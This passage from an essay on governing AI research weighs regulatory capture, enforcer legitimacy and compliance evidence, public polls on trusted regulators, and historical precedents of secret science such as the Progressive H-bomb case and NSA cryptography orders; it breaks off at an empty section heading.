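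Thomas Metcalf's article *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, August 2025), summarised by the Longterm Wiki, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organisations use the rules to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Metcalf for the claim that the industry is susceptible because it innovates rapidly, its firms know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These are reasons to expect capture, but Carpenter and Moss would still want evidence that it had happened.

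Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for such evidence in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and checked for them in 100 articles, 25 from a collection researchers had shared among themselves and 75 from Reuters coverage around three global AI summits. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. The most common justification for resisting regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of the articles.

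These counts are weaker evidence of capture than the title suggests. The mechanisms include hyping a technology, complaining of unfair treatment and disregarding existing law, such as copyright, none of which requires a regulator to change anything. The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The 25 shared articles came from a collection that the researchers had built around the subject, and lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of them but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure the extent of capture or what causes it. Their list is more useful as a guide to where an investigator might look for capture.

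### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

According to the incumbent-protection argument, large AI companies favour strict safety rules because the rules burden their competitors more. R Street bases its version on the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it sinful, and bootleggers because a ban removed their legal competitors. On this view, sincere safety campaigners are the Baptists, and their moral case makes it easier for politicians to support rules that benefit the largest developers. R Street thinks those developers have a strong motive to favour such rules, because the price of generative AI, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023 and new entrants keep matching the leaders.

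Some behaviour by AI companies fits this account. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI systems. Reason, a libertarian magazine, described this as "cozy crony capitalism". One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies might want the law to codify what they already do, so that competitors would have to pay for it too.

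Suppose a rule costs every laboratory, whatever its size, $5 million a year in paperwork, audits and staff, and each laboratory keeps 20 per cent of its revenue as profit.

| | Large laboratory | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Profit before the rule | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Compliance cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 25% |
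| Profit after the rule | $1.995 billion | Loss of $1 million |

The small laboratory closes. If all its customers move to the large one, they bring in $4 million of extra profit, which doesn't quite cover the large laboratory's own $5 million compliance cost. If five such rivals close, the extra profit is $20 million and the large laboratory gains $15 million overall. But suppose the rule also delays its next model, costing it 1 per cent of its revenue, or $100 million. The large laboratory then loses $85 million even though all five rivals have closed, and has good reason to lobby against the rule.

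A fixed cost protects incumbents only when the rule does little to slow them down and they have many small rivals it could drive out. A rival that can afford a billion-dollar training run would hardly notice a $5 million cost, and one of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues dismissed the worry about entry barriers for roughly this reason. Legislators can also exempt small firms, as California does from its heaviest duties. For a developer above the state's $500 million revenue threshold, $5 million would be less than 1 per cent of revenue. However, an exemption may leave dangerous work at a small laboratory outside the rule.

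The unequal burden in the example is not evidence of capture either, because a fixed cost weighs more on small firms regardless of who wrote the rule or why. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* made a similar reply to the critics in 2023 and pointed out that some of the challengers were also asking for government intervention.

The stronger reply is that AI companies often lobby for weaker rules. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* accepts that the industry seeks stricter regulation in some places, but notes that OpenAI lobbied the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" category, which carries legal requirements. Smaller companies do this too. The French start-up Mistral sought an exemption from the EU's AI Act with the help of Cédric O, a former French minister with a stake in the company. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared that capture would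 produce weak rules or none, while only three discussed its use against competitors. One of those three thought that developers had no interest in regulatory barriers yet because they had not commercialised their products, a reason that is much weaker now.

Pressure on regulators can also come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, universities, health-care providers and media companies. These groups would have reason to push for limits that protect their work, whether or not the limits made anyone safer.

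A weak rule, like a strict one, does not prove capture, since lawmakers may honestly decide that a stricter rule would do more harm than good. Carpenter and Moss's standard would require evidence that companies got a protection removed and that the public was worse off for it. One possible case is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose drafting involved industry participants. Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections became optional. Proving capture would still require showing that the companies sought those changes and that the drafters made them largely for that reason.

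## How an enforcer's legitimacy changes what a limit does

The argument that legitimacy affects a limit's results has three premises:

1. People obey an enforcer they accept, and they tell it what they know.
2. Obedience and information make a limit more accurate and more effective.
3. An enforcer that must answer for its decisions is less likely to misuse the limit.

An enforcer can have acceptance without accountability, as the popular censor does, so the argument works best for an enforcer that has both.

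### Evidence from police and courts

Much of the research on acceptance and obedience concerns the police. Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone in the spring of 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. According to *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991), a review of Tyler's book on the study, Tyler concluded that people obey the law mainly because they think the forbidden act is wrong or the law's demand is legitimate, and less out of self-interest. Their sense of legitimacy depended heavily on whether the police and courts followed fair procedures, which included giving people a chance to speak.

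Tyler interviewed the same people twice, which helped him work out cause and effect, such as whether a bad encounter with the police led people to lose respect for them. But only 291 people in the second round had been in an encounter where something was at stake for them. Hamilton warned that several causal models might fit such data, and that this part of the study most needed replication. Hamilton also suspected that the findings might hold only in stable, prosperous democracies, because a fair hearing may not satisfy people who are short of food.

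Later studies found a modest link between believing an authority is legitimate and complying with the law. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance* (Walters and Bolger, 2019) pooled 95 samples with 112,313 people and found a correlation of 0.14 overall, and 0.225 in the seven samples that followed people over time. If half of all people saw the police as legitimate and half of all people obeyed a certain law, a correlation of 0.225 would mean that about 61 per cent of those who saw the police as legitimate obeyed it, compared with 39 per cent of the others.

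Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, object that such correlations don't show that fairer policing would raise legitimacy and so make people more law-abiding. People form their view of the police over a lifetime, from their history, family and community, so meeting a few polite officers may hardly change it. Trinkner and colleagues (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, explain that causation could also run the other way, with people's compliance shaping how fair and legitimate they think the police are. A habitual thief, for example, might come to resent the police.

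In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) tested the theory that fair treatment works by raising legitimacy. They ran a randomised trial on 120 high-crime streets in three American cities, half of which got officers with 40 hours of training in fair and respectful treatment. Observers who did not know which officers had been trained found that the trained ones listened more and showed less disrespect. The trained officers also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests, and their streets had 14 per cent fewer recorded crime incidents than the others during the trial. Yet residents in both groups saw the police as about equally legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that this does not support the theory, although other officers still did roughly half the policing on these streets and may have kept opinions from changing.

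The systematic review *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* has a similar gap. Police programmes intended to build legitimacy improved every outcome, including compliance and cooperation, but the effect on legitimacy itself was not statistically significant. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, is more confident that experiments have shown a causal link between fair treatment and legitimacy, but it also cites surveys in which people reported high compliance with the law despite having a very low opinion of the police.

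Tyler (2015) argues that perceived legitimacy shapes compliance at least as much as fear of punishment does. The experiments give more support to the narrower claim that fair treatment by an enforcer can improve behaviour, though researchers do not yet understand why.

### Laboratories and states

Nagin and Telep's doubts are mostly about theft and violence, which nearly everyone considers wrong whatever they think of the police, but an AI researcher may consider a banned experiment harmless or even admirable. The enforcer's legitimacy could therefore matter more for research limits, because the researcher's own conscience gives them less reason to obey.

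Enforcers may lose legitimacy when they punish acts that people agree with. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people read about a man whom the police had punished for a peaceful protest with a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service. Readers rated the legitimacy of the police at 3.15 out of 7 when he was protesting against corruption, and at 4.50 when he was protesting against laws that ban cruelty to animals. Readers in the corruption group were also less willing to obey the same police in future. A later experiment also varied the police's reputation for fair procedure, and only agreement with the punished act predicted willingness to obey.

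The cases were imaginary, and Alam and Rai measured what people said they would do. But the results suggest that an office could give every laboratory a fair hearing and still lose researchers' respect if it punished work they admired. To keep that respect, it would have to persuade them that the work was dangerous.

A company also makes decisions differently from a person. Executives who expect billions from a new model may simply compare the profit with the fine. Their engineers are more like the citizens in the police studies, and their opinion of the enforcer may affect whether they tell it about a secret experiment. Walters and Bolger include one sample that resembles regulation more than policing, 359 Australian tax offenders. Belief in the tax office's legitimacy correlated at 0.22 with their later compliance. Across all the samples, though, the link between legitimacy and compliance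 was stronger for the police than for other authorities.

*Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) extends the argument to whole governments, which it expects to collect taxes and enlist soldiers more easily if people accept their right to govern. The argument is harder to extend to relations between states. A government might follow an international inspector's orders because it expects its rivals to follow them too, whatever its leaders think of the inspector. Legitimacy could still matter indirectly, since leaders may hesitate to obey a body that their own public distrusts.

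### Whom the public trusts to govern AI

In October 2026, a poll asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these results:

| Body | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI | 33% |
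| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Public confidence in existing institutions is low. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, reports that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

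Most people polled support limits despite this distrust. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Navigator Research found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less.

Trust in the government also seems to depend on who runs it. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70 per cent in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, to 61 per cent in 2026, under Donald Trump. Among Democrats, it rose from 54 to 74 per cent. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but that few thought either party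 had an advantage on the issue. An enforcer under the president's direct control might therefore lose many people's acceptance each time the presidency changed hands.

An international enforcer would start at a disadvantage if people saw it as controlled by the United States or China. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 55 per cent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). The medians were 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China (Pew Research Center, 2025, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*).

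These polls are only a rough guide to compliance. They cover the general public, while a research limit applies to a few thousand specialists who may think differently. People can also trust a body to regulate well without believing they ought to obey it. And "independent experts" may be popular partly because they are still hypothetical. A real panel would have named members and would have to refuse some permits, which could make it less popular.

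### What obedience and information add

An enforcer that can see an activity for itself needs little goodwill. It can find a giant data centre by its power supply and threaten the owner with prosecution. Small experiments are much harder to find, as Scher warned, so the enforcer would depend on people to report what they had seen. Acceptance of the enforcer probably matters most for this kind of research.

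Trust also affects whether the enforcer's decisions are correct, because it affects what laboratories disclose. A laboratory that trusts the enforcer may show it a worrying result early and explain what an experiment is for. One that expects the enforcer to leak its plans or use them against it will disclose only what the law requires. The enforcer will then approve some dangerous work and refuse some harmless work because it can't tell them apart. Too friendly a relationship, though, can lead the enforcer to adopt the laboratories' outlook, a problem known as cultural capture.

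The benefit of extra obedience depends on the type of danger. Suppose ten laboratories could each run a forbidden experiment, and each experiment carries the same independent risk of disaster. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster.

| Laboratories that obey | Each experiment has a 5% risk | Each experiment has a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 26% | 98% |
| 8 | 10% | 75% |
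| 10 | 0% | 0% |

Every laboratory that obeys a limit noticeably reduces the risk of disaster if each experiment is fairly safe. But if a single experiment has an even chance of ending in disaster, an enforcer that persuades four laboratories out of ten to obey barely reduces the overall risk, which remains very high even when eight out of ten obey.

### Whether accountability prevents misuse

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) use game theory in *Trust AI Regulation?* to study when a regulator will do its job. Each round of their game involves one user, one AI developer and one regulator, each from a large group. The user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system. The developer decides whether to pay extra to make it safe. The regulator decides whether to pay for enforcement, and gets its funding only if the user adopts the system. Players tend to copy members of their own group who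 are doing better, so the model does not assume that anyone is fully rational.

In the basic version, enforcement never pays. Let *x* be the share of users who trust the system, *y* the share of developers who comply, *c*<sub>R</sub> the cost of enforcement and *v* the cost of punishing a developer who cheats. A regulator that enforces the rules changes its own payoff by

−*c*<sub>R</sub> − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*.

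Enforcing the rules leaves regulators worse off whatever users and developers do, because an idle regulator receives the same funding. Regulators therefore stop enforcing and developers stop complying, however large the fines are. Users keep using unsafe AI if it still does them some good, and abandon it if it harms them on balance.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the government rewarded regulators for catching unsafe developers, which sometimes produced a cycle. Regulators enforced the rules, so developers complied. With nobody left to catch, regulators stopped enforcing, and the unsafe developers returned.

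The other remedy was to let users see a regulator's record and refuse AI systems if the record was bad. An idle regulator then lost its funding. In the simulations, the funding was worth 4 units and enforcement cost either 0.5 or 5 units. If all users check the record and all developers comply, enforcement leaves a regulator 3.5 units better off at the lower cost but 1 unit worse off at the higher. This remedy therefore works only when enforcement is cheap enough. That may not be true of frontier AI, since testing it takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

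The model supports the premise about misuse only indirectly. Its bad regulator saves money by doing nothing, but never punishes a critic by refusing a permit. Users in the model can also stop using a product, but a secret experiment has no customers. The nearest equivalent would be a legislature that cuts the budget of an office with a bad record. Alalawi and colleagues also leave out companies' freedom to move abroad and much of the race between them, and they say researchers still need to test the model's predictions against real events.

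Accountability helps prevent misuse only if whoever the enforcer answers to opposes it. An official whom a minister can dismiss at any time is highly accountable to that minister. If the minister wants to silence a laboratory, that accountability makes misuse more likely.

### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how compliance and misuse combine. All the numbers here are hypothetical.

Net effect = *cB* − *L* − *mM*

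Here *c* is the level of compliance, from 0 to 1, and *B* is the harm the limit would prevent if everyone complied. *L* is the value of the useful research it blocks, *m* is the chance that someone misuses the limit, and *M* is the harm from that misuse. Let *B* be 100, *L* be 20 and *M* be 150.

| Enforcer | *c* | *m* | Harm averted | Research lost | Expected harm from misuse | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
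| Trusted | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80 | 20 | 7.5 | +52.5 |
| Distrusted | 0.4 | 0.3 | 40 | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Obeyed but prone to misuse | 0.8 | 0.3 | 80 | 20 | 45 | +15 |
| Well behaved but often ignored | 0.4 | 0.05 | 40 | 20 | 7.5 | +12.5 |

The limit does much more good than harm under the trusted enforcer, but it is worse than no limit under the distrusted one. Either higher compliance or a lower chance of misuse would make the limit worthwhile under the distrusted enforcer.

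The assumed difference in compliance, from 0.4 to 0.8, is about twice what the police research would suggest. If trust raised compliance only to 0.6, the trusted enforcer's score would fall to +32.5, still far above −25. With these numbers, the case for a legitimate enforcer doesn't depend on strong evidence about obedience, because so much of the difference in scores comes from misuse.

A large enough hazard can justify a poor enforcer. The distrusted enforcer breaks even at *B* = 162.5, where 0.4*B* equals the 65 units of lost research and expected misuse. If the limit could avert more harm than that, this enforcer would be better than none, although a trusted one would score +102.5 at *B* = 162.5.

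This reasoning fails if the harm from misuse grows with the hazard. The power to decide who may build a very dangerous technology is probably worth more to a would-be autocrat than the power to license a mildly dangerous one. If *M* is always 1.5 times *B*, as in the table, the distrusted enforcer's net effect is 0.4*B* − 20 − 0.45*B*, or −20 − 0.05*B*, which is negative for any hazard and gets worse as the hazard grows. With this enforcer's values for *c* and *m*, a larger hazard improves the net effect only if *M* is less than about 1.33 times *B*.

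The formula also assumes that 40 per cent compliance averts 40 per cent of the harm. In the example of ten laboratories with very dangerous experiments, that level of compliance averted less than 2 per cent. A poor enforcer may therefore be hardest to justify when a single defector could cause the disaster.

Keeping *L* fixed is another simplification. A distrusted enforcer with bad information would probably forbid more harmless work, which would raise *L*. But laboratories that ignored the enforcer would continue useful research as well as dangerous research, which would lower *L*.

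### When people stop checking

Acceptance can also make an enforcer more dangerous. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models the relationship between AI companies and their users, and defines trust as checking on the other party less often. If users trust a company fully, it can shift more and more risk onto them. The model is about companies, but a licensing office could exploit trust in a similar way. Journalists who admired it might stop asking for its records, and judges might defer to its experts.

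An enforcer that people consider legitimate might also gain more power. Sunshine and Tyler, in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, examine whether people who consider the police legitimate are more willing to support policies that empower them. A public that saw an AI enforcer as legitimate might let it extend a limit on dangerous experiments to research that merely embarrassed the enforcer.

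In the illustrative model, the enforcer that is obeyed but prone to misuse scores +15. If nobody checks it, the misuse might last longer and spread further. Doubling *M* to 300 would lower the score to −30, slightly worse than the distrusted enforcer's −25. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, users guard against this by basing their trust on the regulator's record, which requires someone to keep publishing that record even when the regulator is popular.

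## Classified science and rules that cannot be examined

Outsiders can judge an enforcer by its record only if they can see it. Secrecy law often prevents this by letting the enforcer hide the research, its reasons for restricting it, and sometimes the restriction itself. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because an official who explained in public exactly why a weapon design was dangerous would reveal the design. American governments have restricted science in this way since the Second World War, so there is a long history of what enforcers do when few people can check them.

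### Secret from birth

Most official secrets are secret because an official read a document, judged that its release would harm national security, and classified it. The "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, applies without any such decision. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. A physicist who worked out part of a bomb design at home from library books would therefore have created a secret. The lawyer James Goodale pointed out in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government does not have to show that anybody classified or leaked the information.

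A rule this broad leaves officials with discretion. It covers far more than they could police, so they have to choose which of many possible violations to pursue.

### The *Progressive* case

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with no security clearance. The government sued, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren forbade the magazine to publish the technical parts. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, believed this was the first such order against a publication in American history.

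The magazine argued that Morland had only assembled public information. The government conceded that some of it was public but argued that the combination was new and dangerous. Warren accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some unproductive approaches. He decided the case on a "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, which people could later repair, but a mistaken ruling in its favor might help to cause a nuclear war.

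This is a serious argument, and people make similar ones for limits on AI research. But it favours the government whenever officials describe a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely, unless somebody can test their claims. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him, but decided it would only add to the opinions he already had.

Eight years earlier, a knowledgeable outsider had made a great difference in a similar case. When the government tried to stop the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, it presented its worst example of possible harm in a judge's private chambers. The example was a decoded North Vietnamese message, which a courier brought in several sealed envelopes. A *Post* reporter whom the judge had allowed into the room recognised the text and found it in a published volume of Senate hearings. The press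 critic Ben Bagdikian told this story, and the House Committee on Government Operations repeats it in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

In June *The Progressive* asked Warren to lift the order. Two government reports on hydrogen weapons had been on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for several years. Both sides agreed that one revealed the three concepts the government was trying to protect. Warren refused, ruling that officials had declassified the reports by mistake and that this did not put the secret in the public domain. He could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them.

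Secrecy also made it harder for the defendants to argue their case in public. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told the public radio network MPR (1979) that the court order stopped him from saying whether a Milwaukee newspaper's article on the same subject was accurate. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, one of the rulings was classified, so the defendants could not read it.

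The case ended because another publication, a Madison newspaper, printed a letter about the bomb on 16 September. The letter, by a computer programmer named Charles Hansen, included a diagram and a list of key components. The Justice Department dropped its suit the next day. UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) reports that a department spokesman called the issue moot because the letter had exposed the three concepts, and said the disclosure had injured the United States. An appeals court dismissed the case in October without deciding whether Warren had been right.

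The lawsuit probably helped spread the information. By suing, the government signaled that Morland had got something important right, and reporters and amateurs went looking for it. Nobody has shown that his article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, though such evidence might itself be secret.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

A government that keeps secrets also decides who may discuss them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead anyway. In December 1953 the commission, now led by Lewis Strauss, a supporter of the bomb and a personal enemy of Oppenheimer, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance.

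A three-man board held a closed hearing in the spring of 1954. The charges included Oppenheimer's old friendships with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The FBI eavesdropped on his conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to Strauss. His lawyers had no clearance and had to leave the room when the board discussed classified evidence. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed by four votes to one. The commission announced its decision a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

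The commission had some grounds for concern. Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about an approach made on behalf of Soviet intelligence, and the commission's majority said it based its decision on his character and associations, not his opinions. But officials had known most of the facts in 1947, when the commission cleared him. Since then, mainly his advice on the bomb and the commission's leadership had changed, which is fairly strong evidence of political misuse. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, US energy secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

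A scientist who loses a security clearance can lose influence over policy as well as a job. After Oppenheimer lost his, he could still speak in public, but he could no longer read the documents he needed to argue about weapons policy, and officials could dismiss him as out of date. Other scientists with clearances could see that they might be treated the same way if they opposed official policy.

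### Sealed patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to inventions in any field. If the head of a defence agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for two years. Each order lasts at most a year, but agencies can renew it. Inventors may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

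The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that these protections had done little. The annual limit did not apply during a national emergency, and Truman's 1950 declaration of one kept orders in force without review until March 1979. No court had examined whether an order was appropriate. Inventors had filed 29 compensation claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and at least ten had been denied. Some orders seem to have lasted through neglect. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in 1970, but the order on its patent application stayed in force until 1975.

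The best evidence on the harm done by such orders comes from the Second World War, when an earlier law allowed them. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, studied a programme that kept more than 11,000 patent applications secret, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. He identified 8,475 of them in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, most of which stayed secret after the war.

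Gross first compared companies' patenting before and after the war. The larger the share of a company's wartime applications in a field that had been made secret, the less likely the company was to patent in that field afterwards. The table shows the estimated change in a company's chance of patenting anything in a field in 1946–50 for each extra 10 percentage points of its wartime applications there that had been made secret.

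| Companies | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | −2.7 |
| Without government war research contracts | −4.0 |
| With such contracts | +1.2 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −6.7 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −2.2 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

Gross measured the effect on later inventors by using the fact that the Patent Office cancelled nearly all the secrecy orders at once, in November 1945, so an application from 1940 had usually been secret for much longer than one from 1945. He compared sealed patents with unsealed ones from the same year and technical class, and tested whether the gap in citations depended on the filing date. Among companies without war research contracts, sealed patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by any later patent, relative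 to comparable unsealed patents. Gross found no such effect for the war contractors, who could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. The gap was largest in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so long secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the ideas.

These results don't show that the whole economy invented less. Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, and the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. But the orders mostly hurt small companies and those without a government customer. Gross notes that large firms might even gain if secrecy held back their rivals. A secrecy rule can therefore protect incumbents even if nobody lobbied for it.

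### The dispute over cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious research on codes. When university researchers entered the field, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that their papers would help other countries do the same. No born-secret law covered cryptography. In April 1977 two NSA officials suggested to the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the academic work, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptography. The foundation replied that it had already checked and that no such directive covered research. That July an NSA employee warned an engineering society that its members might break export law by discussing their work. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

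In 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders against two inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, whose research the National Science Foundation had funded. After newspapers reported on the order, a more senior NSA committee reviewed it and found it unwarranted because the material had already appeared in print. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers. The other invention was a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three colleagues. Inman approved that order himself after his reviewers disagreed, reasoning that the agency should "err on the side of national security" when in doubt.

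Publicity did more for Davida than the formal right of appeal. It also improved the system, since Inman began requiring senior officials to approve new orders, and the NSA cancelled 62 old ones in a single year. Of the seven orders still in force in 1980, six covered inventions more than forty years old. The order on Davida looks like an honest error, by the test that the enforcer corrects its mistakes when someone points them out. But an inventor who fully obeyed such an order would have struggled to attract publicity.

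The NSA could also influence research by funding it. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA cipher, that it would not fund parts of a proposal. The NSA wanted to fund them instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency might later want to classify the results and cut off the money if he objected. He would have had no hearing at which to contest such a decision.

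Inman also sought an agreement with researchers. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education, which included Davida, proposed that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, with no penalty for ignoring its advice. Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary review would harm the field. While the group was still working, the House committee had complained that the group's public members lacked documents they needed, including a Justice Department opinion on whether export controls on cryptographic research were constitutional. Courts took up that question in the 1990s, in cases about export licences. Still, the voluntary scheme gave the NSA a reason to be persuasive, because authors could stop sending papers if they found its requests foolish.

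The strongest argument against restricting this research was that it protected people. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, argued that the United States had more computers than any other country and so had the most to lose from weak public codes. Banks, shops and hospitals now depend on cryptography that came out of this academic work, which supports his argument. An agency whose job included reading other people's messages was poorly suited to weigh that benefit.

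In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it came from universities or open scientific publication. It argued that the United States would stay ahead by making discoveries faster than its rivals, which required scientists to criticise and build on one another's work. It favoured keeping restrictions only in a few narrow areas where research quickly became military technology, the Soviet Union stood to gain soon, and no other country was likely to supply the information.

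Those conditions fit some AI research better than they fitted most science in 1982, because a new training method can go from an idea to a working system in months. The last condition is harder to meet when several countries have strong laboratories.

### When secrecy bought time

Secrecy has probably slowed the spread of some weapons. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, some 26 years after the first American test, although the magazine's lawyers said the information was easy to find. As an example of how long a simple idea can elude experts, he also noted that French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked an elementary point about how a nuclear chain reaction multiplies, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. But nations also need factories, materials and a reason to want the bomb, so it is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to the delay.

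In 1940, American physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing work that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. The results they withheld included a measurement by Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard suggesting that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was too impure, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, as the German project had many other problems. The American physicists understood the danger and chose the rule themselves, without an order from any official.

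In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists were no longer publishing in journals. He concluded from their silence that the research had become secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

Gross found that the wartime patent orders kept technology out of public view. Technical words that first appeared in the titles of sealed patents became markedly more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. Enemy governments may still have learned of the inventions through spies. But secrecy that lasts a few years can be useful if defenders use the time. Gross also found that, among companies without war research contracts, shorter secrecy did less harm to follow-on invention.

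### Safeguards and how they fared

President Carter's 1978 order on classification forbade American officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare anyone embarrassment. Later orders kept the ban. It is hard to enforce because an official who wants to hide a mistake can cite national security, and the people who might object cannot read the document.

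In 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) to protect basic research. Under the directive, which adopted the Corson panel's approach, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should formally classify the work instead of using vaguer pressure. This gives researchers a clear line, but the directive leaves existing statutes in force, including export laws, and a president can revoke it. It also excludes proprietary research, so it would do little to protect most of the work inside frontier AI companies.

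Since 1995, people who have been refused when they asked an agency to declassify a document have been able to appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. The panel has released at least part of most documents it has decided on, although its members come from the same departments that keep the secrets. This suggests that agencies' first refusals were often too broad. But appeals can take years, and they don't cover Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act.

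A commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reviewed the whole classification system in 1997. It described secrecy as a form of government regulation that differs from other forms because the public cannot know its extent or content. It found that officials classified too much, and too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. Since the rules rested mostly on presidential orders, each president could rewrite them. The commission wanted Congress to put them into law, make officials weigh the public benefit of disclosure, and end most secrecy after ten years unless an agency renewed it. It thought these changes would also protect the secrets that mattered, because people take a classification stamp more seriously when officials use it sparingly. Congress did not pass such a law.

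### The withheld weaknesses of December 2026

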